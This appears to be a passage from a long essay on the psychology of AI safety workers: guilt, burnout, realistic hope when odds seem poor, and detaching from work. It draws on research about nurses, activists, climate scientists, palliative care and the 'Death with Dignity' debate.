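Vallerand and colleagues tested the idea in *On the Role of Passion for Work in Burnout* (2010). They surveyed 97 nurses in France once, then followed 258 nurses in Quebec over six months. In Quebec, harmonious passion predicted rising satisfaction with work and less conflict between work and the rest of life, while obsessive passion predicted more conflict. Burnout tended to fall among nurses who were satisfied with their work and to rise among those whose work conflicted with the rest of their lives.

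This is better evidence than most research on callings because it follows people over time, but it doesn't prove that the kind of passion made the difference. A reasonable schedule may make it easier for a nurse both to feel harmonious passion for her work and to stay well. Obsessive passion also has more opportunity to do harm in AI safety work. When a nurse's shift ends, another nurse takes over the ward, but a researcher can check on an experiment from bed, and nobody takes over worrying about it for her.

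Groups can encourage self-sacrifice too. Paul Gorski, who studies burnout among activists in the United States, and Cher Weixia Chen interviewed 22 social justice and human rights activists for *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (2015). The activists described conflict with other activists and a culture of selflessness in which people seldom talked about burnout or how to avoid it. For *Relieving Burnout and the "Martyr Syndrome"* (2015), Gorski interviewed 14 education activists who had burned out and then taken up practices such as yoga or meditation. He argues that movements often treat looking after oneself as self-indulgence, which puts their members at greater risk of burnout.

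Gorski studied only activists who had burned out, so he could not compare them with activists who faced the same expectations and stayed well. Some of those he studied may also have blamed the movement for exhaustion that had other causes. Still, the pressure they described is much like the pressure on an AI safety worker who comes in on Sunday to avoid looking less committed.

### From special knowledge to guilt in AI safety

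In AI safety, the devotion often begins pleasantly. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez described feeling a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She felt she had learned something important that few people were taking seriously, and she found the ideas as enjoyable as good science fiction. Therapists who treat people in the field told her this is common. Greenberg added that people in many domains are drawn to special knowledge about the fate of the world, and that such knowledge often comes with a community.

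The same belief can also cause guilt. Someone who believes she is one of the few people who understand the problem may feel that nobody else will make up the hours she takes off. Rodriguez admitted that her guilt was connected to a feeling of being special. She thinks it is more realistic that she plays a small part, and that working a few extra hours a week will not decide whether things go well.

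In a field of 2,000 people who each work forty hours a week, someone who works forty-four increases the total hours worked by one part in 20,000. But a person who believes that extinction is at stake may think even that increase is worth giving up an evening for, so the calculation seldom relieves guilt.

Feeling special also gives people the nerve to attempt something difficult, so Greenberg would not start by trying to weaken that feeling. He compares guilt to a smoke detector, which goes off when a person seems to have broken a moral standard. The person can then check whether the alarm is justified. Someone who feels guilty about not working eighty hours a week can ask whether morality really requires everyone in her position to do so. This is useful for people who find, on reflection, that they don't believe it does, but it does less for those who examine the standard and still accept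 it.

Status makes guilt harder to examine, because a person can mistake wanting admiration for a sense of duty. Greenberg thinks that people can keep competing over who works hardest even when nobody admires it anymore. In Vallerand's terms, a researcher whose standing among her friends depends on her hours already has one element of obsessive passion, even if she sincerely cares about the danger.

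### Advice on working without guilt

Greenberg recommends replacing guilt with other motives. He borrows a distinction from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. "Dirty fuel" means driving oneself with harsh self-criticism. It often works, which is why many high achievers use it, but it is painful and may end in burnout. "Clean fuel" is any motive without those drawbacks, such as curiosity, the company of a collaborator or pleasure in getting better at something.

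People are afraid to give up self-criticism because they have always relied on it to get work done. Greenberg therefore suggests trying other motives on small, low-stakes tasks. Someone who wants to learn a subject so that her colleagues won't think her ignorant can ask herself whether she has any other reason to learn it. If part of it interests her, she might start with a project on that part, even if a textbook would be quicker. She may also find that she has no other reason, which Greenberg thinks is worth knowing.

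Nate Soares covers similar ground at greater length in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays from the 2010s. Soares has led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, so he wrote believing the stakes were very high. He asks readers with a vague sense of not doing enough to find the specific thing they believe they have failed to do, because they can act on that. He also asks them to stop forcing themselves with the word "should", and instead to imagine being free to leave the task undone and see whether they still want to do it.

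Soares also argues that guilt is useful only as a threat. If the prospect of guilt stops a person from breaking a promise, she never feels guilty. If she feels guilty every week, the threat isn't working, and she would do better to look for the pattern behind her failures and try changing it, as she would with an experiment that kept going wrong.

No trial has tested any of this advice, from "clean fuel" to Soares's essays. The readers who say the essays changed their lives are the people the essays suited. Soares's point about weekly guilt is still persuasive, because anyone can check it against their own weeks. It is much less certain that people can change their motives and work just as well, and for some people it may be false.

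Greenberg also advises people to keep several values. His approach, which he calls valuism, starts from what a person actually values for its own sake, usually including friends, family, honesty and pleasure as well as reducing other people's suffering. He thinks people feel the pull of a value more strongly the longer they neglect it, and that this is one cause of burnout. When two values conflict, the advice in Rodriguez's written summary is to choose deliberately, without pretending the other value never mattered. Rodriguez said she had to grieve for the part of her that wanted to work eighty-hour weeks before she could settle on becoming a mother.

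She also raised the objection that what people value may differ from what they ought to do, and that perhaps someone ought to give up having a child if her career would do more good. Greenberg replied that he doesn't believe in an "ought" that holds regardless of anyone's goals, though he acknowledged that many philosophers disagree. To those who do believe in one, he replies that even people who are sure of their duty have a human psychology and will suffer if they ignore it.

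The second reply justifies only as much friendship and leisure as she needs to keep working, so she ends up treating her friends as a means of staying productive. Greenberg warns against this because, in his experience, people who must justify everything by its impact start to deceive themselves about their motives, and claim to see their friends because it makes them more effective. To get the full benefit of his advice, a person probably has to accept that her friends matter to her apart from the mission.

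### A researcher who comes to doubt her work

Suppose a researcher has spent four years on a method for detecting deception in AI models. It fails on each new generation of models, and she begins to suspect it will never work on the systems that matter. She moved cities for this work, her friends do it too, and it is the first thing she mentions when strangers ask about her.

A strong calling may make it harder for the researcher to face the question of whether her method works. Among the research that Thompson and Bunderson review, Dobrow and Tosti-Kharas found that music students with a sense of calling judged their own talent less accurately and were less willing to listen to discouraging career advice. Lysova and colleagues suggest that people whose work defines them consider fewer alternatives. Praskova and colleagues found that a calling made people more adaptable, but their measure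 mostly captured resilience to setbacks. That resilience will help the researcher through a bad year if her method is sound, but it will also help her keep going for a fifth year if the method is a dead end.

Meaning-focused coping carries the same risk, because she could comfort herself with the thought that the work is still worthwhile when it isn't. Setting new goals and reordering her priorities are safer, because they lead her to ask what she wanted the method for and whether another project would serve that purpose better. Schabram and Maitlis found that animal shelter workers whose sense of calling had come under strain took three different paths, two of which ended in leaving the organisation. Leaving can be reasonable, for example if the researcher gives up her job and her method to join a more promising project that serves the same purpose.

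People seem likely to cope better when work is only one of several things that give their lives meaning. In the 1980s, the psychologist Patricia Linville proposed something similar about what she called self-complexity, which is roughly the number of distinct roles and sides that a person sees in herself. The more she sees, the less a failure in one should spill over into the others. Linville's 1987 study questioned about a hundred students twice, two weeks apart. Among those who had been through many stressful events, the students with more complex views of themselves were less depressed and less often ill at the second session.

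Later research has been much less encouraging. In 2002, Eshkol Rafaeli-Mor and Jennifer Steinberg pooled the studies and found almost no overall relationship between self-complexity and wellbeing, and only mixed support for the idea that self-complexity protects people under stress. Self-complexity also differs from having several sources of meaning. A woman may think of herself as a researcher, a cyclist and a sister but care deeply about only one of these roles.

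There is no good evidence that people with a single source of meaning are worse off in general, and many of them may do very well while the work goes well. They probably suffer more when that source fails, though even this is uncertain. The researcher has another reason to keep up her choir and her friendships outside the field. If dropping the method would end a project but leave most of her life intact, it is easier for her to look at her results honestly. She could decide before the next experiment what result would persuade her to stop, and tell a colleague who has no stake in the method.

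## Realistic hope when the odds may be poor

A researcher whose method fails can switch to a better one, but it is harder to know what to do if she suspects that nobody's method will work in time. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez said therapists had told her that some patients in this position come to feel powerless as they learn how hard the problem is, and conclude that their efforts don't matter because humanity is doomed anyway.

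Telling AI safety workers that the odds are good would be dishonest if the odds are bad, and many of them know the evidence too well to believe it. They need a kind of hope they can keep even if they think success is unlikely.

### Hope, optimism, denial and resignation

Realistic hope is commitment to a good outcome that a person thinks is possible, without inflating her estimate of its probability. Suppose four colleagues have read the same evidence, and it supports about a 30% chance that humanity will get through the arrival of very powerful AI safely. Anna is an optimist who thinks the chance is 80% and works hard because she expects to succeed. Ben is in denial; he decides that the newspapers have exaggerated the danger and stops reading about it. Carla is resigned; she accepts the 30% and gives up. Dina has realistic hope; she also accepts the 30% but keeps working for the good outcome.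 Optimism is fine when the evidence supports it, but Anna's effort depends on her high estimate, which could soon fall.

Psychologists have distinguished hope from optimism in much the same way. *Hope and anticipation in education for a sustainable future* (Ojala, 2017) reviews several of their theories. Richard Lazarus described hope as wishing for a goal to come true even though the odds don't greatly favour it. On this view, people need hope only when things are difficult, and they can have it as long as they think the goal is possible.

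The American psychologist C. R. Snyder tied hope to action, in answer to critics who had long suspected that it was an excuse for doing nothing. He described a hopeful person as someone who has a goal, can think of routes to it, and believes she can motivate herself to use them. Someone who wants the law to require independent tests of AI models might start with a national bill. If the bill fails in committee, she can try a state legislature, or ask the companies to accept outside testers voluntarily. By Snyder's definition, she would lose hope if she ran out of routes or stopped believing that she could follow one, even if she still wanted the law just as much.

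Snyder was thinking mainly of private goals such as recovering from an illness. Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, has studied young people's hope for a tolerable climate, which no individual can bring about. Some of them face the problem but also see reasons for hope, such as how much more people know about climate change than they used to. Ojala calls this constructive hope. Others base their hope on denial. They think the media exaggerate, or that the harm will happen far away and long after they are dead. A third group dwells on the idea that everything will get worse and that humanity deserves it. Ojala thinks that both denial and this rigid pessimism let people escape the responsibility to act.

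Ojala tested the distinction by surveying 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults. In both groups, those with more constructive hope reported doing more for the environment, even after Ojala controlled for their values, knowledge, gender and social influences. Those whose hope rested on denial reported doing less, and among the teenagers this held after the same controls. So what a person's hope is based on seems to matter a good deal. But Ojala surveyed everyone only once, and the link may arise partly because acting makes people hopeful. A teenager's habits at home are also very different from a full-time job in AI safety.

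Worry and constructive hope can go together. The University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents* found that most adolescents who were distressed about the climate also did something for the environment. Distress can also paralyse people.

Ojala's review also recommends mental contrasting, a technique that the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen studied. A person pictures the future she wants and then the obstacles in its way. In Oettingen's experiments, this tended to strengthen commitment among people who expected to succeed and weaken it among people who didn't. An AI safety worker who thinks the odds are poor would probably do better to try it on a goal she has a fair chance of reaching, such as getting one dangerous behaviour tested before a release.

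### Climate scientists who expect to miss the target

Climate scientists are the best available example of people who work for an outcome they don't expect. The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to keep global warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. Three surveys have asked IPCC report authors what they think will happen. *Nature* ran the first, which Scientific American reprinted as *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021). The other two, both from 2024, are The Guardian's *‘Hopeless and broken’* and *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, by Wynes, Davis and colleagues.

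| Survey | Replies | Warming the respondents expect by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, 2021 | 92 of 233 (about 40%) | Six in ten expect at least 3°C; 4% think the world might keep to 1.5°C |
| The Guardian, 2024 | 380 of 843 (45%) | 77% expect at least 2.5°C; 6% think the world will keep to 1.5°C |
| Wynes and colleagues, 2024 | 211 (23%) | 86% expect more than 2°C; the median estimate is 2.7°C |

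Most of the authors didn't reply to each survey, and pessimistic authors may have been more likely to reply. Wynes and colleagues reweighted their sample to match all IPCC authors by gender, continent and working group, and the averages hardly changed. This reweighting can't correct for pessimists replying more often, but three surveys with different response rates found similar results, so the low expectations are probably real.

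The scientists' feelings are more mixed. Two-thirds of *Nature*'s respondents did some kind of climate advocacy, though most respondents also reported the distress described earlier. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s climate researchers reveal the emotional side of science* asked 80 researchers about their outlook. About 36% chose "alarmed but determined", 35% were cautiously optimistic, and 27% were deeply pessimistic, disengaged or emotionally tired. Other researchers analysed letters in which climate scientists described their feelings. According to The Conversation's *Climate anxiety is real*, hope at first looked like the most common positive emotion, but on closer reading it was not always simple or positive.

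Some of the scientists told The Guardian why they carry on. Henri Waisman, a policy researcher in France, regularly feels despair and guilt, but he reminds himself how much has changed since he started in 2005 and that every tenth of a degree matters. According to the newspaper, each extra tenth exposes 140 million more people to dangerous heat. Camille Parmesan was ready to quit around 2009 and thought of becoming a nightclub singer, until she saw how committed the young activists were at the UN summit in Copenhagen. Ruth Cerezo-Mota, a climate modeller in Mexico, became depressed after a meeting in Singapore and for a while could do little more than survive. She went back to work so that powerful people could never say they hadn't known.

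Cerezo-Mota's reason is closer to duty than to hope, although she gets "a bit of hope" from watching younger people fight. Hope therefore doesn't explain all the persistence in these surveys. The surveys also leave out people who lost hope and left the field, since they would probably not be on a list of recent IPCC authors. But the surveys do show that a person can expect to miss a target by a wide margin and still do serious work towards it for years, so an AI safety worker would be wrong to think that only optimists can keep going.

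### How palliative care moves hope from cure to other goals

Doctors and nurses who look after dying people have to deal with hope when what a patient most wants is out of reach. *Hope and despair in cancer and other illnesses*, a framework for clinicians, advises them to help patients hope for what they can still have, such as less pain, time with friends or a reconciliation. Corpuz (2025), in *Hope at the end of life*, describes patients who stop asking how long they have and start asking "What remains possible for me?"

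The order of the steps matters. Suppose a man with cancer has put all his hope in an operation, and a scan rules it out. His doctor tells him so, kindly but plainly, and doesn't hurry to console him. A week later he says he would like to sit through his daughter's wedding in June without falling asleep, and the doctor changes his painkillers to help with that. If she had talked about the wedding before he knew about the scan, she would have been distracting him. According to the clinical framework, doctors who avoid the prognosis may spare themselves discomfort but often leave patients alone with their fears.

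Protecting someone's hope can also do harm. *How are agency and autonomy understood in children's palliative and end-of-life care?* describes families and clinicians who try so hard to preserve hope that they leave young patients out of decisions. A manager who hides bad news from an AI safety team to protect morale may make the same mistake, and the team will probably find out anyway.

Much of this is clinical advice and description, which is weaker evidence than a trial. *Meanings and Experiences of End-of-Life Patients and Their Family Caregivers* notes that unrealistic hopes of a cure are common near the end, so patients don't automatically move on to other goals. *Hope of Recovery in Patients in the Terminal Phase of Cancer* surveyed 246 patients in Poland, who had little hope of recovery but trusted their doctors and were moderately satisfied with their treatment. People can apparently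 lose hope of a cure and still trust those treating them.

The practice needs one large change to fit AI safety. Once treatment has stopped working, a dying patient loses little by giving up on a cure, but an AI safety worker who gave up on preventing catastrophe would be abandoning the job while it could still succeed. She can keep that hope and add smaller ones, such as hoping that her tests will catch a model that helps people commit fraud, or that she and a colleague will make up after a quarrel. These smaller hopes are worth having in their own right, and some will come true this year.

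### The argument that hope is usually available

Greenberg and Rodriguez made a short case for hope on the podcast. It goes roughly like this:

1. Hope requires only that a good outcome is possible, not that it is likely.
2. People seldom have good grounds for being nearly certain of doom.
3. So most people who fear an AI catastrophe can hope for a good outcome without deceiving themselves.

The first premise is consistent with Lazarus's view, but it isn't enough to motivate someone to act. Someone might believe that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving and that the outcome depends entirely on luck. She could hope for survival as people hope for good weather, but she would still have no reason to go to work. To have the kind of hope that Snyder described, she also has to think that something she can do might make a difference.

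On the second premise, Greenberg says that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and he points out elsewhere in the conversation that very clever people who have studied these risks disagree about them. This works well against certainty but less well against someone who puts the chance of doom at 97%, because she already accepts that she could be wrong.

The odds depend heavily on whether catastrophe or survival requires more things to happen. If catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 90% chance, then the chance of catastrophe is about 59%. But if survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, then the chance of survival is only about 3%. People who hold the second view can reach very high estimates of doom without making an obvious mistake. They should be less sure that the view itself is right, since a single route to safety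 they haven't thought of would raise the 3%.

Other people's opinions may also seem more uniform than they are. Wynes and colleagues asked IPCC authors for their own views and for estimates of their peers' views, and the answers were strongly correlated (0.62 for the amount of warming). As a result, authors with extreme expectations tended to think they were close to the average. An AI safety worker whose friends all expect doom could easily make the same mistake.

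The conclusion that people can hope is therefore sound for most of them, though they may still not feel any hope.

### Acting for the cases in which effort matters

When the odds look bad, Rodriguez divides the possible futures into those in which humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, those in which AI was never a serious danger, and those in which people's efforts decide the outcome. She can't help in the doomed or the safe futures, so she acts as if she is in one where effort matters.

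Suppose a researcher gives the doomed futures a 50% chance, the safe ones 30% and the ones that depend on effort 20%. If she is choosing between two safety projects, Rodriguez's advice is right. Neither project changes anything in the other 80%, so the better one is the one that does more good in the 20%.

Rodriguez's rule can mislead her when she compares work with the rest of her life. A Saturday with her father is worth having in any of these futures in which they are both alive. If she thinks effort has a 20% chance of mattering but plans as though it were certain to, she will overrate Saturday's work by a factor of five. She should use the rule to choose what to work on, and her full estimate to decide how much of her life to give to that work.

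A researcher can also easily keep narrowing the cases she plans for. She might assume that governments will sign a treaty, then that her method will work, then that every company will adopt it. If each has a 20% chance given the ones before it, she is planning for a future with a 0.8% chance of happening, and she may have stopped thinking about the world she actually lives in.

### Whether hope biases the estimate

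That danger is part of a wider objection. A person may start with Dina's attitude and slowly adopt Anna's estimate, because working for something they expect to lose is unpleasant. Defining realistic hope as hope that doesn't change the estimate doesn't guarantee that anyone can hope that way.

There is a hint of this among climate scientists. Wynes and colleagues found that IPCC authors who specialise in solutions gave a median chance of 40% that warming would reach 3°C, while those who study impacts and adaptation gave 60%. The researchers had predicted such a gap, partly because people who work on solutions know more about recent progress and can think of hopeful examples more easily. But they found no significant differences between the groups on the other questions, and nobody yet knows whose estimate is better.

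Fear can bias people too, so giving up hope wouldn't make anyone neutral. When climate scientists faced the charge that their emotions undermined their objectivity, Lisa Schipper of the University of Bonn replied in Islands Business' *‘We have emotions too’* that no science is free of bias and that researchers have to take steps to stop it from taking over. An AI safety researcher could write down her estimate of the chance of success when she joins a project and make a fresh one six months later. If it has risen by 20 percentage points and she can't name anything in the world that would explain the change, it probably comes from a better mood since joining the project.

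### "Death with Dignity" and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was so worried about false hope that he proposed giving up most hope. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing "Death with Dignity" as the institute's new strategy. The title was an April Fool's joke, but he meant most of the rest. He thought humanity's chances of survival were so poor that doubling them would take them "from 0% to 0%", which would hardly motivate anyone. He therefore suggested that people stop setting their hearts on survival and try to help humanity die with a little more dignity.

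Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds earns one bit of dignity. One doubling raises a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival to about 2 in 1,000, and a 50% chance to about 67%. Both earn one bit, though the second rise is more than 150 times as large in percentage points. This gives people who think the odds are terrible a goal they can make visible progress toward, at least on paper. Ten doublings would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 51%, so anyone who earns enough dignity is also saving the world. Yudkowsky agreed, but told his readers not to get their hopes up.

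His proposal resembles palliative care in that it replaces a goal that is probably out of reach with one that people can attain. Unlike palliative care, though, it asks everyone to keep working toward the original goal as well. He also wanted them to keep "mentally living in the world you think is reality", however sad it was.

In the best-known reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) shared Yudkowsky's aim but disliked his wording. Ladish borrowed a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a player who is losing badly. A good player in that position knows she will probably lose, but she stops trying to limit the damage, works out which cards could save her, and plays so that she will win if she draws one. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but far more motivating,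 since to most people "dying with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He had also just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

Commenters on Ladish's post saw problems with the analogy to Magic. A player can often work out her outs, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI. Someone who believes she has found the only one may take reckless risks for it and ruin others she never noticed. One commenter added that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to find than one that solves the problem, so a few misguided readers could outweigh the good the post did. Another imagined a hundred people playing to different outs and getting in each other's way. Ladish accepted the worry about reckless plans as legitimate, but thought too few people were trying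 to come up with good plans at all.

For anyone who follows Rodriguez's advice, Ladish also distinguished between betting on an unlikely event because it would be convenient, which is a mistake, and working on something unlikely because humanity can't survive without it, which can be reasonable even when other necessary pieces are missing. A researcher who assumes that governments will sign a treaty should therefore ask whether every good outcome requires one or only her own plan does.

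Yudkowsky and Ladish recommend nearly the same actions, so the choice between them depends mostly on which framing helps a particular person stay honest and keep working. Ladish was very confident only that the dignity framing was bad for Ladish. The evidence on either side is a few people's reactions, so a team leader would be unwise to impose one slogan on everybody.

### When weighing the evidence does not help

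A therapist may take a frightened AI safety worker through a standard exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, which treats distress partly by changing unhelpful thoughts. Greenberg gives the example of a client who is upset because a friend hasn't texted back. The therapist helps her identify the thought behind the feeling, perhaps that the friend no longer likes her, and asks for the evidence for and against it. The client remembers that her friend is moving house this week and feels better.

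Reweighing the evidence for a fear helps when the fear is larger than the evidence justifies. An AI safety worker may have spent years on the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. If her therapist asks her to weigh it again, she will probably reach the same conclusion, and she may also feel that the therapist doesn't take her seriously. A therapist who has never read about AI risk also lacks the knowledge to correct her estimate.

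This limit applies to one exercise and is not a reason to avoid cognitive behavioural therapy. The same worker may believe that her colleagues secretly think she is a fraud, or that people will die if she takes a weekend off. Those thoughts are much more like the one about the unanswered text, and looking at the evidence could help with them.

It may be more useful for a researcher to ask how much fear she wants to feel. Greenberg borrows a thought experiment from the psychologist David Burns, in which a person imagines a dial that controls how strongly she feels an emotion. In a conversation recorded by 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez had just said that great fear seemed proportionate to the truth. When asked about the dial, she saw at once that she would turn her fear far down, though not to zero, even though her estimate of the odds had not changed. TurnTrout, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher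 included in Scammell and DivineMango's collection, similarly argues against Yudkowsky's gloom that even if the future of the universe looks horrible, rationality does not require a person to be miserable about it.

Acceptance-based therapies go further in this direction. The best known is acceptance and commitment therapy, which the psychologist Steven Hayes and his colleagues developed from the 1980s onwards. The therapist teaches clients to notice a frightening thought as a thought, let the fear be there without struggling against it, and do what matters to them anyway. The therapist doesn't argue about whether the thought is true. A client might learn to say "I'm having the thought that we won't make it" and then go back to the email she was writing.

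In 2015 Jacqueline A-Tjak and colleagues pooled 39 randomized trials of acceptance and commitment therapy for various mental and physical problems. It did better than waiting lists, placebos and usual treatment, but not reliably better than established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. It may suit AI safety workers because it doesn't require their fear to be mistaken, but the trials didn't test this.

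### Whether acceptance slides into giving up

"Acceptance" is an awkward word for people whose job is to prevent what they are accepting, but Greenberg uses it narrowly to mean no longer rebelling mentally against the fact that a catastrophe could happen. Rodriguez adds in her written summary that this is not resignation. Greenberg's example is a patient who probably has a year to live but might survive if she does everything right. She accepts that she may well die and goes to every treatment. If she denied the danger, she might skip treatments, and she would probably have to keep fighting off the thought of death.

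Greenberg also describes acceptance as moving one's baseline. Someone who loses $3,000 of her $10,000 to a scam feels awful whenever she sees $7,000 in her account, while someone who had $4,000 and receives $3,000 is delighted by the same balance. The sooner the scam victim gets used to having $7,000, the sooner she stops suffering.

But the woman in the example, once at peace with having $7,000, may never ring the bank, which might have refunded the money. Similarly, an AI safety worker who has got used to expecting catastrophe may stop looking for ways to avoid it. Greenberg would reply that she should accept the danger but not the outcome. A tired person could lose sight of that difference, and she can't tell from feeling calm which one she has accepted. She would learn more by looking at what she has done in the past month. If she no longer objects to weak plans or starts anything difficult,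 she has probably become resigned.

It may help to act before feeling hopeful. Greenberg points to behavioural activation, an effective treatment for depression in which people list things they usually enjoy or value, predict how much they will enjoy each one, do it, and rate it. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted. He thinks this is related to the way some people in his survey became less anxious once they started working on the problem. They didn't have to settle whether life had a point before they felt better.

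### What is lost if everyone may die

Some of what gives climate scientists hope isn't available to an AI safety worker who expects extinction. Waisman can tell himself that 2.6°C of warming is better than 2.7°C, but extinction has no milder version. Parmesan keeps going for the sake of young people, who would also die. Cerezo-Mota wants it on record that the powerful knew, but nobody would be left to read that record.

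The philosopher Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) has the same limit. Lear wrote about Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people in North America, who lived to see the buffalo disappear and his people confined to a reservation. For a Crow man, living well had meant being a hunter and warrior, and suddenly that was impossible. Plenty Coups still hoped that the Crow would find a good way to live, although he couldn't yet say what it would be. Lear calls this radical hope because it outlasts a person's idea of a good life. But some of the Crow had to survive to find the new way of living. Lear's account could help people who fear that AI will take away their work or make society unrecognisable, but it offers much less to those who expect human extinction.

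C. S. Lewis told his readers that they were all going to die anyway, so the atomic bomb should find them "working, teaching, reading, listening to music, bathing the children". The reminder that we are mortal can console people about their own deaths, but not a mother who had expected her children to outlive her. His advice to keep bathing the children still holds, because a bath is worth giving that day whatever happens later.

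Some kinds of partial success also remain possible. Extinction is all or nothing, but people can lower its probability by degrees, and cutting it from 20% to 19% would be an enormous achievement, even though nobody could see it. Delaying a catastrophe from 2030 to 2040 would give billions of people ten more years to live and researchers ten more years to find a way to prevent it. Most harms AI could do fall short of extinction, so a safety worker who thinks the worst is likely can still reduce fraud or make a biological attack harder.

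Nothing can make up for the loss of later generations. Clinicians let dying patients mourn before discussing other goals with them, and people who expect extinction may also need to mourn first. Rodriguez lets herself feel sad about the futures in which nothing she did could have helped, then goes back to working for the futures in which she might make a difference.

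## Rest and limits when catastrophe is expected within years

Even a hopeful researcher has to decide when to stop working. If she thinks people have only a few years to make AI safe, an evening off can look like a waste of scarce time. Trouble switching off from work was the most common complaint in Greenberg's survey. Occupational psychologists know a fair amount about why switching off matters, and many public health staff were unable to do it during a long emergency.

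### How detachment from work restores people

Psychological detachment means being mentally away from work during time off. The psychologist Sabine Sonnentag and a colleague introduced the idea to stress research in 2005. *Recovery from job stress* (Sonnentag and Fritz, 2014) divides it into doing no work and not thinking about work. A woman who leaves the office at six but spends dinner thinking about how to reply to her manager has stopped working but is still thinking about work.

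In their view, stress does most of its harm by continuing after its cause has gone. Suppose a tester discovers at four o'clock that a week of her results is wrong. Her heart speeds up and her mood sinks. At seven she is still tense, and the tension keeps reminding her of the afternoon. She starts to dread tomorrow, opens her laptop, sleeps badly and begins the next day tired. If she plays football that evening instead, the game may take up enough of her attention to interrupt this cycle. She still has to fix the results in the morning, but she is in a better state to do it.

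The same account explains why people find it hardest to detach from work when they most need to. A bad day leaves them more tense, and tension makes it harder to stop thinking about work. Sonnentag and Fritz found that a heavy workload predicts poor detachment, which predicts burnout and lower life satisfaction. A weekend gives people another chance to recover, though a bad enough week can prevent that too.

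*A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work* (Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah, 2017) pooled 91 samples with 38,124 employees. Those who detached more reported less exhaustion and better sleep, and they did their core tasks somewhat better. They also tended to be less creative and less inclined to do useful things outside their job description. The result on creativity matters for researchers, who may get some of their ideas while thinking about work in their free time. These correlations can't show that detachment caused any of this, since people with easy jobs also find it easier to detach. *Psychological detachment from work predicts mental wellbeing of working-age adults* is somewhat better evidence because it followed people over time.

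People can learn to detach from work, at least a little. Researchers pooled 30 studies of courses and other programmes, with 3,725 participants, and found an average effect on detachment of d = 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of people who took part would detach better than the average person who didn't. *Promoting recovery in daily life*, the plan for a newer trial, describes this as a small to moderate effect from a mixed set of methods. Longer programmes worked better, as did programmes for older people, so the effect may be smaller in AI safety, where workers tend to be young. The figure measures detachment, and the benefit to health could be smaller.

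According to UNC Charlotte's *Ryan Grant explains how vacation time impacts employee well-being* (2026), Grant's team pooled studies of holidays and found that the gains in wellbeing and performance lasted 43 days on average. *We Continue to Recover Through Vacation!* pooled 13 studies of holidays that averaged 11 days and found a modest improvement in wellbeing (d = 0.25). Someone who takes all her leave in August may have little benefit left by mid-October, so she might do better to spread it out.

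### Switching off from a danger that is also in the news

By Sonnentag and Fritz's definition, a nurse who spends the evening worrying about her mother's health has still detached from work. The definition is harder to apply to an AI safety researcher who lies awake wondering whether her daughter will live to grow up, because she is thinking about both her family and the subject of her job. A course that teaches her to stop thinking about unfinished experiments after work may do little to ease that worry.

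The news makes it harder for AI safety workers to rest. Word of every new model or alarming interview reaches their phones at home, and checking can feel responsible. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenberg argued that checking usually makes no one safer. He estimated that at least 97% of the time, a person who checks a stressful story is only reminded of a danger they already knew about.

Reading every post about AI catastrophe can keep the fear of it alive, though people sometimes defend the habit as a way of facing their fears. Greenberg illustrates this with a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend constantly checks the weather reports and cancels if the forecast is doubtful. He learns only that flying is safe for people who watch the weather, so he stays afraid however often he flies. Rodriguez pointed out that the danger from AI, unlike the danger from flying,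 may be real, but reading every post about it still doesn't reduce the danger.

Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. Someone who works on AI policy needs more, but she can choose a few reliable sources and read them during working hours. Once she trusts that she won't miss anything important, she has less reason to check the news at ten at night. He also suggests replacing scrolling with something restful that she will be glad to have done, such as walking the dog or ringing a friend. People often replace the scrolling with more work instead, which leaves them as tired as before.

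Nobody seems to have tested this advice on people who fear an AI catastrophe, but it fits research in which exercise and absorbing activities with other people both predict better detachment.

### Public health workers who could not take time off

*Symptoms of Depression, Anxiety, Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder, and Suicidal Ideation* (Bryant-Genevier, Rao and colleagues, 2021), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is the largest study of rest during an emergency. Professional associations emailed an anonymous online survey to about 24,000 members in March and April 2021 and asked supervisors to pass it on to their staff. Replies came from 26,174 people in state, tribal, local and territorial health departments.

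About 37% of respondents had symptoms of PTSD in the previous two weeks, 30% had symptoms of anxiety and 8% had suicidal thoughts. The original report gave 32.0% for depression. *Correction and Republication* (2021) lowered this to 30.8%, because the researchers had wrongly scored 420 incomplete questionnaires. Just over half had symptoms of at least one condition. The survey used short screening questionnaires, so these results are not diagnoses.

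PTSD symptoms were more common among people who worked longer hours, affecting 27% of those who worked up to 40 hours a week, 40% of those who worked 41 to 60 hours, and 54% of those who worked more. They were also more common among people who couldn't take time off when they needed it (52%) than among those who could (28%).

Of the 8,586 people who said they couldn't take time off, only 18% said their employer didn't allow it. More said that they would fall behind (64%), that nobody could cover for them (61%) or that they would feel guilty (59%). An AI safety researcher could have the same three reasons for not taking time off, even with unlimited leave.

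The survey can't show that missing time off made people ill. A depressed worker may feel too guilty to ask for a day off, or fall so far behind that she can't face taking one. Badly run departments may refuse leave and also distress their staff in other ways. Bryant-Genevier and colleagues compared each factor without adjusting for the others. People in distress may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

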